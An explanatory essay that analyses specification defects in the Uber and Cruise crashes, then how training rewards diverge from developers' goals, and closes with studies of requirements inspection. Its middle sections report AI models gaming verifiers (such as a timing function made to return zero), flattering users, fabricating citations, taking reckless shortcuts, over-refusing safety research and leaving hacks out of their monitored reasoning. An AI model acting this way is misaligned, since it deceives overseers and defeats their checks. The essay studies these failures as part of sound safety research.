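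These figures are rough. They are based on brakes that respond instantly and a car that starts with no braking, though it was already slowing gently for its turn. If the braking builds up from that gentle slowing, the 35 mph figure falls to about 31 mph. The figures are also based on the woman standing still. Braking at 7 m/s² would have delayed the car by about 0.4 seconds, long enough for her to walk another half-metre.

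A simulation by Volvo suggests that the extra time could have mattered a lot. The SUV came with Volvo's own emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off whenever it was driving. Volvo modelled 20 variations of the woman's movement and found that its system would have braked 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided her in 17 of them, because the slower car gave her time to get clear. In the other three, it would have hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but a British test centre, Thatcham Research, got similar results on a track with a dummy pushing a bicycle.

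### False alarms and the operator

Uber told NTSB that it suppressed braking because of false alarms. A system still in development will sometimes detect a hazard that isn't there, and braking hard for it on a busy road is dangerous. Uber's records list 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving its cars in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The records don't show how many of these followed unnecessary braking. NTSB accepts that a brief suppression may be technically reasonable, but it objects to combining one with a rule against braking when a collision is unavoidable, while also switching off Volvo's system.

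Uber switched it off because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the car's brake module had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. After the crash, Uber changed the frequency of its radars and worked with Volvo to set priorities between the systems, so both could run at once.

All of this depended on the operator. Uber assumed that an attentive person would see a real hazard and brake before the software needed to. In one sense, that was realistic. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start responding. The streetlights lit her path well enough, and nothing blocked the view.

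The one-second delay was too short for a handover, though. Exponent, an engineering firm that later analysed the San Francisco crash for Cruise (2024), cites research in which attentive drivers took 1.1 to 1.6 seconds on average to respond to hazards they expected, and about two to three seconds to respond to unexpected ones at night. An operator who first noticed the hazard when the software did would therefore usually have reacted too late, so the rule depended on the operator noticing it earlier.

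The operator in Tempe was streaming a television show on a phone. Cameras in the car showed that she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. On the previous lap, she had looked down continuously for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. She looked down again six seconds before the crash and up about one second before it.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight, and failure to deal with *automation complacency*, the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a machine that rarely fails. This tendency gets stronger as the machine improves. By the time of the crash, Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and the operator had completed it 73 times in autonomous mode.

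Each car had a camera facing the driver's seat, so Uber could check whether its operators were watching the road, but supervisors told NTSB that they rarely reviewed the videos, and usually did so only after someone had reported a possible violation. Even these few checks had identified 18 operators who broke the phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. NTSB found no evidence that anyone had ever reviewed a video of the operator in the Tempe crash.

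About five months before the crash, Uber had also stopped putting a second operator in each car. This person sat in the passenger seat with a laptop and, according to the written job description, mainly noted unusual events. A new tablet made the note-taking simple enough for the operator in the driver's seat to do alone, and the change let Uber run more cars. But the second operator had also helped watch the road and, by being there, reminded the first to pay attention, which the tablet did not do. NTSB concluded that removing the second operator took away a layer of protection and gave the remaining operator more to do.

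Uber brought the second operator back when it resumed testing in December 2018. It also installed cameras that sound a chime and send a report to a supervisor when the person in the driver's seat looks away for several seconds.

### San Francisco: the pullover after the collision

Most public information about the Cruise crash comes from a report that Cruise commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote the main part, on Cruise's disclosures to regulators, and Exponent wrote the technical part, which has many redactions. Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel represented both GM and Cruise, and that its report doesn't cover GM's internal discussions. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combines the timelines from both parts and advises readers to assume that both show Cruise in the best possible light.

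On the evening of 2 October 2023, a Cruise car with nobody inside and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side when a traffic light turned green. A woman stepped onto the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against the pedestrian signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane, then stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph and threw her into the path of the Cruise car. She landed about 21 feet (6.5 metres) in front of it, 0.78 seconds before it reached her. Its software sent the first braking command 0.25 seconds before impact, and the car hit her at 18.6 mph.

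Cruise said in a public statement that its car "unavoidably struck her", but Exponent found that the car could have avoided her completely, allowing for the lag in the brakes, only by braking the moment she landed. Exponent adds that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman objects that Exponent sometimes judges the car as a machine with very fast reactions and sometimes as a human driver. He also argues that braking even slightly earlier would probably have reduced her injuries.

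The car could also have prepared for the danger before she landed. It had tracked both her and the Nissan, and the paths it predicted for them were consistent with a collision. But according to Exponent, the software checked only whether either of them would enter the car's own path, and omitted the case where they collide with each other.

Koopman also criticises the car for speeding up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was walking across its lane. The car sped up because its model correctly predicted that she would be out of the way by the time it arrived. But California's vehicle code requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk, and a slower car would have had more time to react when she came back.

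The worst failure came after the impact. Cruise's software chose its response to a collision based partly on the type of object the car had hit and which side of the car had hit it. The car was supposed to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision with a person, but pull over to the outermost lane after a side collision. Pulling over was meant to bring the car to what the industry calls a *minimal risk condition*, a stable stop that reduces the risk of a further crash.

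The car's front bumper hit the woman, but the software recorded a side collision. At impact she was so close that the car's body hid most of her from the lidar, the laser sensors that the collision system relied on. The lidar could detect only her raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane, and the software did not track her position accurately.

The car ran over her with its left front wheel and stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. It started moving again 0.05 seconds later and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres), at up to 7.7 mph. Her legs were visible to a side camera the whole time, but the software did not classify or track them. The car stopped again because its wheels were turning at different speeds, which the software treated as a mechanical problem. Otherwise, it might have continued for up to 100 feet. The woman survived with severe injuries.

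### A wrong reading or a wrong rule

According to Exponent, the root cause of the dragging was that the car wrongly classified the impact as a side collision. Exponent also lists a map error as a contributing factor. The car was already in the outermost lane when it first stopped, so it didn't need to pull over. But its digital map mislabelled the edge of that lane, and the software rejected the spot.

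The first of these is a failure of perception and the second is an implementation error, so neither is a specification defect. Correcting either one would probably have prevented the dragging that night. If the software had recorded a frontal collision, it would have made an emergency stop, and with a correct map it would have accepted the car's current position as a place to stop.

The car dragged the woman because its software had her in the wrong place. Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, writes that the software "essentially forgot that it had hit a pedestrian", but Exponent rejects part of this explanation. Cruise's collision rules treated anything that was not a vehicle as if it were a person, so the car's failure to keep classifying her as a person made no difference to what it did next.

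If Exponent is right, the rule is harder to defend. It allowed the car to drive on without human confirmation after a side collision with something it had to presume was a person. Even if the software correctly identified a side collision, the person could fall in front of a rear wheel. The rule was safe only if the software could locate the person after the collision, when its sensors were least able to do so.

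In the public version of its analysis, Exponent gives no reason for the rule beyond reaching a minimal risk condition. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have been responding to months of public criticism of its cars for blocking streets and obstructing emergency crews. If so, Cruise gave too much weight to clearing the lane. Koopman proposes that after such a collision, a car should wait for confirmation from remote staff before it moves. The staff connected within five seconds, but by then the car was already pulling over. The downside of waiting would have been a blocked lane for a short time.

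### Questions a reviewer could have asked

The defects in these rules are of the kinds described earlier, and asking a specific question about each one could have exposed it before the crash.

| Rule | Kind of defect | Review question |
|---|---|---|
| Uber: pedestrians away from a crosswalk get no goal | Omitted case | Where do people actually cross on this route, and what path does the software predict for them? |
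| Uber: a new classification erases the tracking history | False domain assumption: a new classification means a new object | If the classification keeps changing, can the software still tell which way the object is moving? |
| Uber: braking waits for one second in an emergency | False domain assumption: the operator is watching | What evidence do we have that operators watch the road, and how quickly can they brake without a warning? |
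| Uber: strict limits on braking and jerk, and no hard braking in an unavoidable collision | Wrong trade-off | If the car detects a person one second before impact, how fast will it hit them, and how many false alarms would it take to justify that? |
| Cruise: the software ignores possible collisions between other road users | Omitted case | What should the car do if it predicts a crash in the next lane? |
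| Cruise: the car pulls over after a side collision with a person | False domain assumption: the software knows where the person is | How does the car establish that nobody is underneath it before it moves? |

Such questions are easy to write after a crash, so the hindsight objection applies to them too. A fair test is whether the people involved could have answered them beforehand.

Uber could have answered two of these questions from what it already knew. It used motorised dummies on a closed course to train its operators to look out for people crossing away from crosswalks, but left this case out of its software. Operators told the NTSB that they met such people routinely. Uber also knew from its own checks that some operators used their phones while driving. It could have answered the question about braking with a short calculation using its own limits.

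It is less clear who at Uber would have asked, because its self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department or dedicated safety manager at the time of the crash. The division's head of operations, who had no background in safety management, also managed safety. NTSB recommended that Uber finish setting up a full system for managing safety risks. Another developer has since acquired the division, and NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* lists that recommendation as closed in April 2024.

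The objection is stronger in the Cruise case, because few reviewers would have thought of a second car throwing a person into the lane at that exact angle. Some staff who discussed the crash afterwards used phrases such as "insane hypothetical" for the idea that the car should have tracked a pedestrian through such a sequence. Koopman replies that a pedestrian being hit and thrown into another lane is quite foreseeable, and that developers' feelings about what is realistic should not replace methodical safety engineering.

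A reviewer who knew that the lidar could not see the area close to the bumper could have questioned the pullover rule without foreseeing the Nissan's involvement. A person can end up under a car after an ordinary collision, and the reviewer could have asked how the software would detect that. Exponent itself says that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact of some kind and would not have driven on without investigating.

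## How a reward comes to differ from the goal

Uber's and Cruise's engineers wrote down the rules their cars followed, so a reviewer could have read them. Developers who train a model with a reward have to express their aim as numbers, and training on those numbers produces behaviour that nobody wrote down.

Suppose a company wants an assistant that gives accurate, candid answers in a friendly tone. A training program can't use that sentence directly. The company's researchers split the aim into qualities they can score and choose a grader for each one. A grader may be a program that runs tests on the model's code, a language model with a list of criteria, or a *preference model*, which predicts which of two answers people would choose. It may also use the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users click. The researchers put the scores on a common scale, decide how much each one should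 count, and add them up:

reward = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Each r is a grader's score and each w is its weight. During training, the model writes several answers to the same prompt. In the method that Yan and Hewitt used, the program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. Answers with above-average rewards become more likely, and those with below-average rewards become less likely. This calculation doesn't use the company's original sentence, so a mistake in the graders, their weights or their inputs changes what the model learns.

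### Weights that favour flattery

A user asks for an opinion on a business plan with a serious flaw. One answer points out the flaw, and another calls the plan brilliant. The main signal scores the quality of the advice, and a second signal predicts user feedback. The scores here are invented.

| | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main signal | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| User feedback | 0.4 | 0.8 |
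| Total if feedback has 40% of the weight | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Total if feedback has 50% of the weight | 0.60 | 0.65 |

The main signal favours candour by 0.3, and feedback favours flattery by 0.4. If feedback has weight w and the main signal has the rest, the flattering answer wins when

0.4w > 0.3(1 − w)

which means when w is more than 3/7, or about 43%.

Raising the weight from 40% to 50% is enough to reverse the direction of training. Both graders work exactly as they did before, so testing them separately would not reveal the problem. The flattering answer wins by only 0.05, but training repeats the comparison over many prompts. Some versions of the method also divide by the spread of the group's scores, so a narrow win can push the model as hard as a wide one. OpenAI cited a shift of this kind when it explained why its April 2025 update to GPT-4o was too flattering.

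The weight in the formula can also be misleading. If engineers rescale feedback to run from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, flattery's advantage in feedback doubles to 0.8, and flattery earns the higher reward once w passes 3/11, or about 27%. The advantage also varies between prompts, since someone sharing their first poem may want praise more than the author of a business plan does. If it is 0.6 for poems on the original scale, the threshold falls to one third. A weight of 40% would then produce candour about business plans and flattery about poems, and an average over all prompts could hide this difference.

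The mix of training examples can also act as a weight. Anthropic gives an example in a risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview. Its models had been refusing too many requests for help with AI safety research. Anthropic traced this to an imbalance between datasets meant to teach safe behaviour, which made the models refuse prompts written in certain styles. It fixed the problem by correcting the balance, without adding examples of safety research.

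### OpenAI's goblins

A reward with the right weights still differs from the goal if a grader measures the wrong thing. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes an experiment in which researchers trained models to summarise text and rewarded overlapping words, because overlap is easier to measure than meaning. The summaries scored well but were less useful and less coherent for readers.

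The researchers planted that fault on purpose, but OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes one that its developers introduced by accident. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked it for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which did not look especially alarming at the time.

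The increase in goblin mentions was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI checked where they appeared. ChatGPT users could choose a personality for the model, and one option, "Nerdy", instructed it to be playful and "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so the average Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many goblin mentions as the average response elsewhere.

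The instruction explained some of this, but OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying the habit, since it had grown from one model to the next. OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, scoring the outputs with creatures higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets. OpenAI had wanted a playful style, but the signal it used as a proxy for that style favoured goblins. The 76.2% is a share of datasets, so it doesn't show how strong the preference was.

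OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instruction was present, but during training, creature mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the instruction. The reward's scope was therefore a problem as well as its proxy. Rewarding the model in one setting changed its behaviour in others, where apparently nothing discouraged goblin mentions strongly enough to prevent the rise.

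The habit could also spread through training data. Developers often reuse a model's outputs in *supervised fine-tuning*, where a model learns to imitate example answers. If those outputs mention goblins, the model learns to mention them more, and its own outputs can then become examples. OpenAI found many goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, and found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become verbal tics. IBM Research reports a similar effect in experiments where a student model cheated more after learning from a teacher model that had already learned to cheat.

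OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words from the training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress these mentions.

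OpenAI makes a good case that the reward was responsible, but it doesn't report an experiment that would settle the matter, such as training the same model with and without that reward. Mentions dropped when OpenAI retired the personality, but retiring it also removed the instruction to be playful.

Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, shows how hard it can be to attribute a behaviour to a reward without such an experiment. A grader that counts sources without checking them would reward a model for making them up. Naboulsi tested models at different stages of training on 900 questions about law, science and medicine. Fabrication rose from 4.8% to 56.7% with *post-training*, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. A preference model given only surface features of the citations rated the post-trained answers higher 86% of the time, because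 they contained more citations.

This looks like reward hacking, but Naboulsi had predicted that fabrication would rise most where it was most tempting, and it did not. A model that just follows a request for citations could also produce these results. Naboulsi's answer to whether this is reward hacking is "possibly, but not proven", because the study never changed a reward during training.

Rewards can also fail to cover some situations. When Anthropic's staff began using early versions of Mythos Preview, the model sometimes took reckless measures to finish difficult tasks. Anthropic thinks an important cause was that training didn't cover such situations well enough, though it suspects that errors in the training tasks also contributed. It added tasks that tempt the model to give itself extra access or take destructive shortcuts, and penalised it for doing so.

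### Verifiers that accept wrong answers

Rewards for mathematics and code can differ from the goal because the program that checks the result, called the verifier, may accept wrong answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an answer earns 1 if the verifier accepts it and 0 if it doesn't. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) works out when wrongly accepted answers make a model worse at its task.

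Let p be the share of a model's answers that the verifier accepts, and q the share of those accepted answers that are wrong. If the verifier never rejects a correct answer, then

share of correct answers = p(1 − q)

The average reward is p, so training pushes p up, whatever happens to q. Suppose that at first the verifier accepts 50 of every 100 answers, and 40 of them are correct. After training it accepts 80, of which only 30 are correct. The average reward has risen from 0.5 to 0.8, while the share of correct answers has fallen from 0.4 to 0.3. In general, correctness falls while reward rises whenever

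p × (rate at which q rises) > (1 − q) × (rate at which p rises)

The left side is the correctness lost as wrong answers become a larger share of those accepted, and the right side is the correctness gained as the verifier accepts more answers overall.

Moya and colleagues identify two effects that can raise q. The first, *hack bias*, arises because wrong answers that pass earn the same reward as correct ones, so they influence training more as they become more common. This effect can reinforce itself. The second, *leakage*, occurs when changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones give an even larger boost to wrong answers that pass. For example, learning to handle the cases in a program's tests might help a model write correct solutions, but help it even more to write solutions that handle only those cases. Leakage can also work in the opposite direction and limit wrong answers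 that pass.

The results of the simulations depended heavily on how many of the accepted answers were wrong at the start. When 10% were wrong, correctness rose along with the reward. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout.

The researchers then tested a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, on a task of replacing digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits of each answer. Each prompt included a hint whose last two digits were right and whose earlier digits were wrong, so the model could pass by copying it. After 20 rounds of training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers had made cheating easy by planting the hints and by using wrong answers that would pass the verifier for 30% of the examples in the model's initial training. The result therefore shows that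 reward and correctness can differ this much, but it doesn't measure how much they usually differ.

A developer watching this training run would have seen the reward rise steadily. Moya and colleagues prove that a developer can't, in general, detect such errors from the training record alone, because the prompts, answers and verifier decisions would be identical if every accepted answer were correct. Audits can help because someone who understands the task can read the answers and find mistakes using knowledge the verifier lacks.

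Real verifiers also reject correct answers, a possibility the model excludes. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) cites a study by Zhu and colleagues of five *benchmarks* (standard sets of test tasks) for agents that operate computers. In that study, 15.3% of 150 sampled failing verdicts were wrong. In training, such an error would teach an agent to avoid a correct answer.

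### How common exploitable checks are

Much of the evidence on faulty verifiers comes from benchmarks for measuring models. The same kinds of check can also supply rewards in training. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) calls a verifier *hackable* if an agent can earn full reward without doing the task as instructed. The benchmark KernelBench, for example, has agents write fast code for graphics processors and times it with an ordinary Python function. An agent can replace that function with one that always returns zero, so the code appears infinitely fast.

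Other checks are incomplete. *Veritas* (2026) describes a verifier for a data-processing task that compares five totals but never checks which customer each transaction belongs to. A program that assigns every transaction to "unknown customer" gets a full score. Another verifier searches a statistical script for five text patterns, and a single line of code that never runs can match all five.

Two audits covered tasks in which agents work through a computer's command line. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* reports that Zhong and colleagues examined 1,968 such tasks and found 323 (16%) that leading models could hack when given only the task description. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), three leading models were asked to look for exploits in 1,860 tasks and succeeded on 409 (22%) without seeing the verifiers' code.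 They often found several exploits for the same task, so blocking one could leave others open.

The share depends on what researchers count as a fault. *Veritas* used a narrower test on 106 tasks from DeepSWE, a coding benchmark. It submitted versions of each task's official fix with one block of changes removed. On 36 of the tasks (34%), at least one incomplete fix got full marks. The highest figure is from *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), which repaired or removed 480 of 731 coding tasks (66%), but for faults of every kind, including instructions that didn't match the tests. Only some of those tasks had checks that an agent could exploit.

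A model may not exploit a flawed check even when it could. In most of the audits above, people or models were looking for weaknesses, so the figures don't show how often a model would cheat on its own. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) measured that more directly with eight kinds of task, five of them outside coding, in which unintended actions could earn high scores. Every model they tested exploited most kinds of task at a rate too high to ignore. The rate was highest for Grok 4 and lowest for the Claude models. Reinforcement learning for reasoning raised the rate substantially, as one would expect if training sometimes rewards exploits.

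### Rewards that saw the model's reasoning

A grader can also receive something its makers never meant it to score, such as the reasoning, or *chain of thought*, that many models write before they answer. Developers read this reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, since a model that is about to cheat on a test sometimes writes that it will. But if the reward depends on the reasoning, training may teach the model to write harmless-looking reasoning and cheat anyway. Developers who want to monitor the reasoning therefore try to prevent it from affecting the reward.

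When Anthropic trained Mythos Preview, a technical error gave reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes (an episode is one attempt at a task). The affected tasks were operating graphical interfaces, office work, and a small set of STEM problems. In some cases preference models also had access to the reasoning. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

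Anthropic doesn't know whether the error changed Mythos Preview's reasoning significantly, but considers it plausible that the error had some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets. One of its tests was reassuring because the model did just as well on mathematics problems when researchers replaced its reasoning with a paraphrase, which suggests that it wasn't hiding information in the wording. Results were less reassuring on SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. Among attempts with long chains of thought, the success rate rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview. That rate is still low, and the rise can't be attributed to the error because more capable models might improve at this anyway.

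In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the AI safety group Redwood Research criticised Anthropic for accidentally training against its models' chain of thought (CoT). A separate error had already exposed Opus 4.6's reasoning in less than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training, and Redwood Research thinks Anthropic should have reworked its process when it found that error. It speculates that many teams were building training tasks in parallel and nobody was responsible for checking all of them for this mistake. It estimates that noticing the larger error in the 4.6 models would have taken a few hours of work, and that setting up a fairly reliable process to catch such errors would have taken a couple of person-weeks.

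Redwood Research also praises Anthropic for disclosing the errors and accepts that Anthropic's safety case for these models doesn't rely much on reading their reasoning. It doesn't treat the errors as typical of Anthropic's safety work, and it doubts that they are the main reason Claude models leave some of their thinking out of the chain of thought. Its larger concern is that similar mistakes could invalidate the safety tests of more dangerous models.

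The effects could also outlast the error. Redwood Research warns that later models may inherit distorted reasoning if developers train them on the reasoning of earlier ones. Anthropic uses this kind of training. It began Mythos Preview's training with transcripts from earlier Claude models, and the chain goes back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. The goblins may have reached GPT-5.5 in a similar way.

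### Google's measurements of silent hacking

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a similar mistake at Google, which accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to the model's written reasoning during a small training run. The run did not contribute to any model that Google released. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

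During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

If the 26% is a fair measure of the growth in hacks, these figures imply that the number of hacks the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled, while the number it did mention fell by only about a tenth. So the pressure on the reasoning may have done little to reduce even the hacks the model wrote about. In a comparable run, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant after Google hid the reasoning from the reward. This supports Google's view that the pressure on the reasoning caused the model to leave hacks unmentioned, though it is only one comparison.

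However, a model's reasoning may not reveal a hack even when the reasoning is hidden from the grader. Yan and Hewitt scored only their models' outputs, and the models trained on misspecified rewards hacked in 87% of cases on average, compared with 5% for models trained on the true rewards. A second model that read the reasoning flagged only 18% of the hacks. In one task, the misspecified reward favoured answers that broke a word limit. The models wrote up to three times the allowed length while reasoning mainly about how to stay within it. Even without Anthropic's error, someone reading the chain of thought might have missed much of the reward hacking.

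### Which of these were implementation errors

Anthropic had tried to keep reasoning out of the reward, but its training system didn't match what its developers had specified, which was an implementation error. Google's run also involved an implementation error if its developers had meant to keep reasoning out of the reward. The goblin reward was a specification defect, because OpenAI's developers had chosen a signal that favoured something they didn't want. A verifier also has a specification defect if its author never thought to check the customers' names.

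This difference supports part of Redwood Research's criticism. Engineers could have found Anthropic's error by checking what the reward code received, without judging whether any answer was good. OpenAI had no rule about goblins to check against, so someone had to notice the goblins first. Anthropic checked its training tasks before using them and fixed numerous faults, though it knows that some got through. But it describes that check as a search for reward hacks and for prompts that don't match their rewards, which doesn't cover a grader that receives too much information.

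An older case, Claude Opus 4, is harder to classify. The reward code also had access to the model's reasoning, but Redwood Research attributes this to unclear priorities at Anthropic about whether to prevent it. If Anthropic had not decided this, the code did not violate a specification.

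## Why readers miss defects in a specification

Reviewers compare a specification's text with how they imagine the system working. An attentive reader may notice a wrong statement because it contradicts what they imagined, but a missing statement is harder to notice because there is no text to compare. For example, a reader could have checked Uber's rule for pedestrians at crosswalks and found nothing wrong with it, because the defect was the lack of a rule for pedestrians elsewhere.

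Kantorowitz, Guttman and Arzi, in *The Performance of the N-Fold Requirement Inspection Method*, tested readers on a two-page requirements document for a shop that rents and sells costumes. One line requires support for cancelling orders, but a later line makes guaranteed orders impossible to cancel. A reader can find that conflict by comparing the two lines. The document also doesn't require the stock to be updated when the shop issues an invoice. To notice the omission, a reader has to imagine somebody buying a costume and work out what should happen next.

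The researchers had planted 18 faults in the document, 7 contradictions and 11 omissions, and seven teams of students looked for them. Assuming the researchers' chart numbers the faults in the same order as their list, four of the five faults that the most teams found were contradictions, and all three that no team found were omissions. With so few faults, some of this could be luck, since three faults picked at random would all be omissions about one time in five.

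A run that the researchers discarded provides better evidence. The instructor had not told the students to look for missing information and missing functions, and they found only a few such faults. Students in the other runs had heard a lecture on the types of fault to expect, which real reviewers may not get.

### How much one team finds

In a formal inspection, the members of a small team read a document separately, then meet to combine their findings and discard the false ones. Martin and Tsai (1990), in *N-Fold inspection*, proposed having several independent teams inspect the same document. They tried this on a 22-page requirements document for a railway traffic control system, containing 99 planted faults. Each team of three fourth-year computer engineering students had six hours.

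*An Experimental Study of Fault Detection in User Requirements Documents* (Schneider, Martin and Tsai, 1992) describes a second experiment, which confirmed that a single inspection misses most of the faults. Nine teams of three people each had six hours to inspect 22 pages. According to Kantorowitz and colleagues, one team found 35.1% of the faults on average, and all nine together found 77.8%.

More time might not have helped much. Kantorowitz and colleagues gave one class 20 minutes for the costume shop document and another class 40 minutes, and the two did about equally well. The readers seem to have run out of ideas before the time was up, at least on a document that short.

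These percentages cover only the planted faults. They would be misleading if planted faults were easier or harder to find than the ones people make by accident, and they don't show how many false alarms the teams raised.

### The formula for independent reviewers

Suppose each team has the same probability p of finding any given fault, and that one team's success tells us nothing about another's. The probability that all n teams miss the fault is then (1 − p)ⁿ, so the probability that at least one team finds it is

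1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For the railway document, p is 0.351 and n is 9, so the formula gives 98%. The table compares the formula with the measured results for that experiment and for the experiments Kantorowitz and colleagues ran themselves, including two with first-year students. Their second document described an automatic missile launcher.

| Document | Readers | Found by one team | Teams pooled | Formula | Measured |
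|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railway control | Final-year students | 35.1% | 9 | 98% | 77.8% |
| Costume shop | Final-year students | 38.9% | 7 | 97% | 83.3% |
| Missile launcher | Final-year students | 36% | 8 | 97% | 76.4% |
| Missile launcher | First-year students | 20.1% | 7 | 79% | 58.8% |
| Costume shop | First-year students | 22.9% | 8 | 88% | 62.1% |

The formula always underestimates the share of faults that teams miss. For the railway document, it predicts that nine teams would leave 2% of the faults undiscovered. They left 22%, about what would be expected from three and a half independent teams.

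One reason is that some faults are harder to find than others. Imagine a document in which every team has a 70% chance of finding each fault in one half of the list and no chance of finding any in the other half. A single team will find 35% on average, but no number of teams will find more than 50%. Putting the average probability into the formula hides this. The calculation has to treat each fault separately, with its own pᵢ, and average the results:

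share found by n teams = average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ over all faults

Kantorowitz and colleagues use a simple model that ranks faults from easiest to hardest to find. A team has a 90% chance of finding the easiest fault, and the chance falls linearly to zero down the list. For final-year students it reaches zero about 80% of the way down, so no team finds the remaining fifth. The model predicts that one team will find 36% of the faults and nine teams will find 71%. The nine-team figure is somewhat below the 77.8% measured for the railway document, but much closer than the 98% expected if each team had the same 36% chance of finding every fault.

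The claim that nobody would ever find the last fifth of the faults is doubtful, because the researchers based it on the faults that no team in their experiments found. Some of those faults may have been hard to find rather than impossible. If each team had a 10% chance of finding a particular fault, all seven teams would still miss it 48% of the time.

The readers' shared blind spots are another reason for the gap. Eight teams of first-year students found 62% of the faults in the costume shop document, while seven teams of final-year students found 83% of the same faults. How hard a fault is to find therefore depends partly on what the readers know. Teams from the same course tend to lack the same knowledge, and in the discarded run all the teams had received the same incomplete instructions.

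The counts alone can't distinguish these two explanations, because pᵢ is low both when a defect is hard for everyone and when this class in particular can't see it. If the defect is hard for everyone, more reviewers of any kind will help a little, but if the class shares a blind spot, another reviewer with the same training will probably miss the defect too, and the project needs someone who knows different things.

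### Reading with a method

Giving readers different jobs can reduce the overlap in what they miss. In *Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections*, Porter, Votta and Basili (1995) compared three ways of reading. Some reviewers read without a method and others used a checklist. The researchers thought both approaches left everyone searching unsystematically for every kind of fault. In the third, each reviewer followed a *scenario*, a procedure for finding particular kinds of fault, and different reviewers had different scenarios.

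The experiment involved 48 graduate students in computer science, in 16 teams of three. Each team inspected two requirements documents, using some combination of the three methods. Kantorowitz and colleagues report that the reviewers who used scenarios found significantly more faults than those who used either of the other methods. They add that professionals in a later version found more faults than the students had, but that almost all the statistical comparisons between methods gave the same results.

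This suggests that a procedure for finding defects is more useful than a list of what to look for. But the result comes from particular documents and scenarios, and a scenario can only direct readers to the kinds of defect its author thought of.

*Perspective-based reading* instead gives reviewers different roles. In the version that Basili, Green and colleagues studied, one reviewer reads as a tester, another as a developer and another as a user. A reviewer reading the costume shop specification as a tester might try to write a test for the stock level after a sale and find that the document doesn't specify what the level should be. Basili and colleagues assumed that the combined perspectives would cover more of the document. The N-fold experiments can't confirm this, because they varied the number of teams without giving them different roles. Reviewers can also use other methods to search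 for omissions more directly, by working through the system's possible states and hazards.

### Experts designing rewards by trial and error

A reward function can be much shorter than a requirements document and still be harder to review. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts and found that 92% had used trial and error to design their most recent reward function.

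The researchers then gave a small task called Hungry Thirsty to 30 people: one postdoctoral researcher, 22 PhD or research master's students, and seven advanced undergraduates. An agent moves around a square grid with food in one corner and water in another. It is hungry unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. At each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks. The goal is for the agent to be hungry for as few of the 200 steps as possible.

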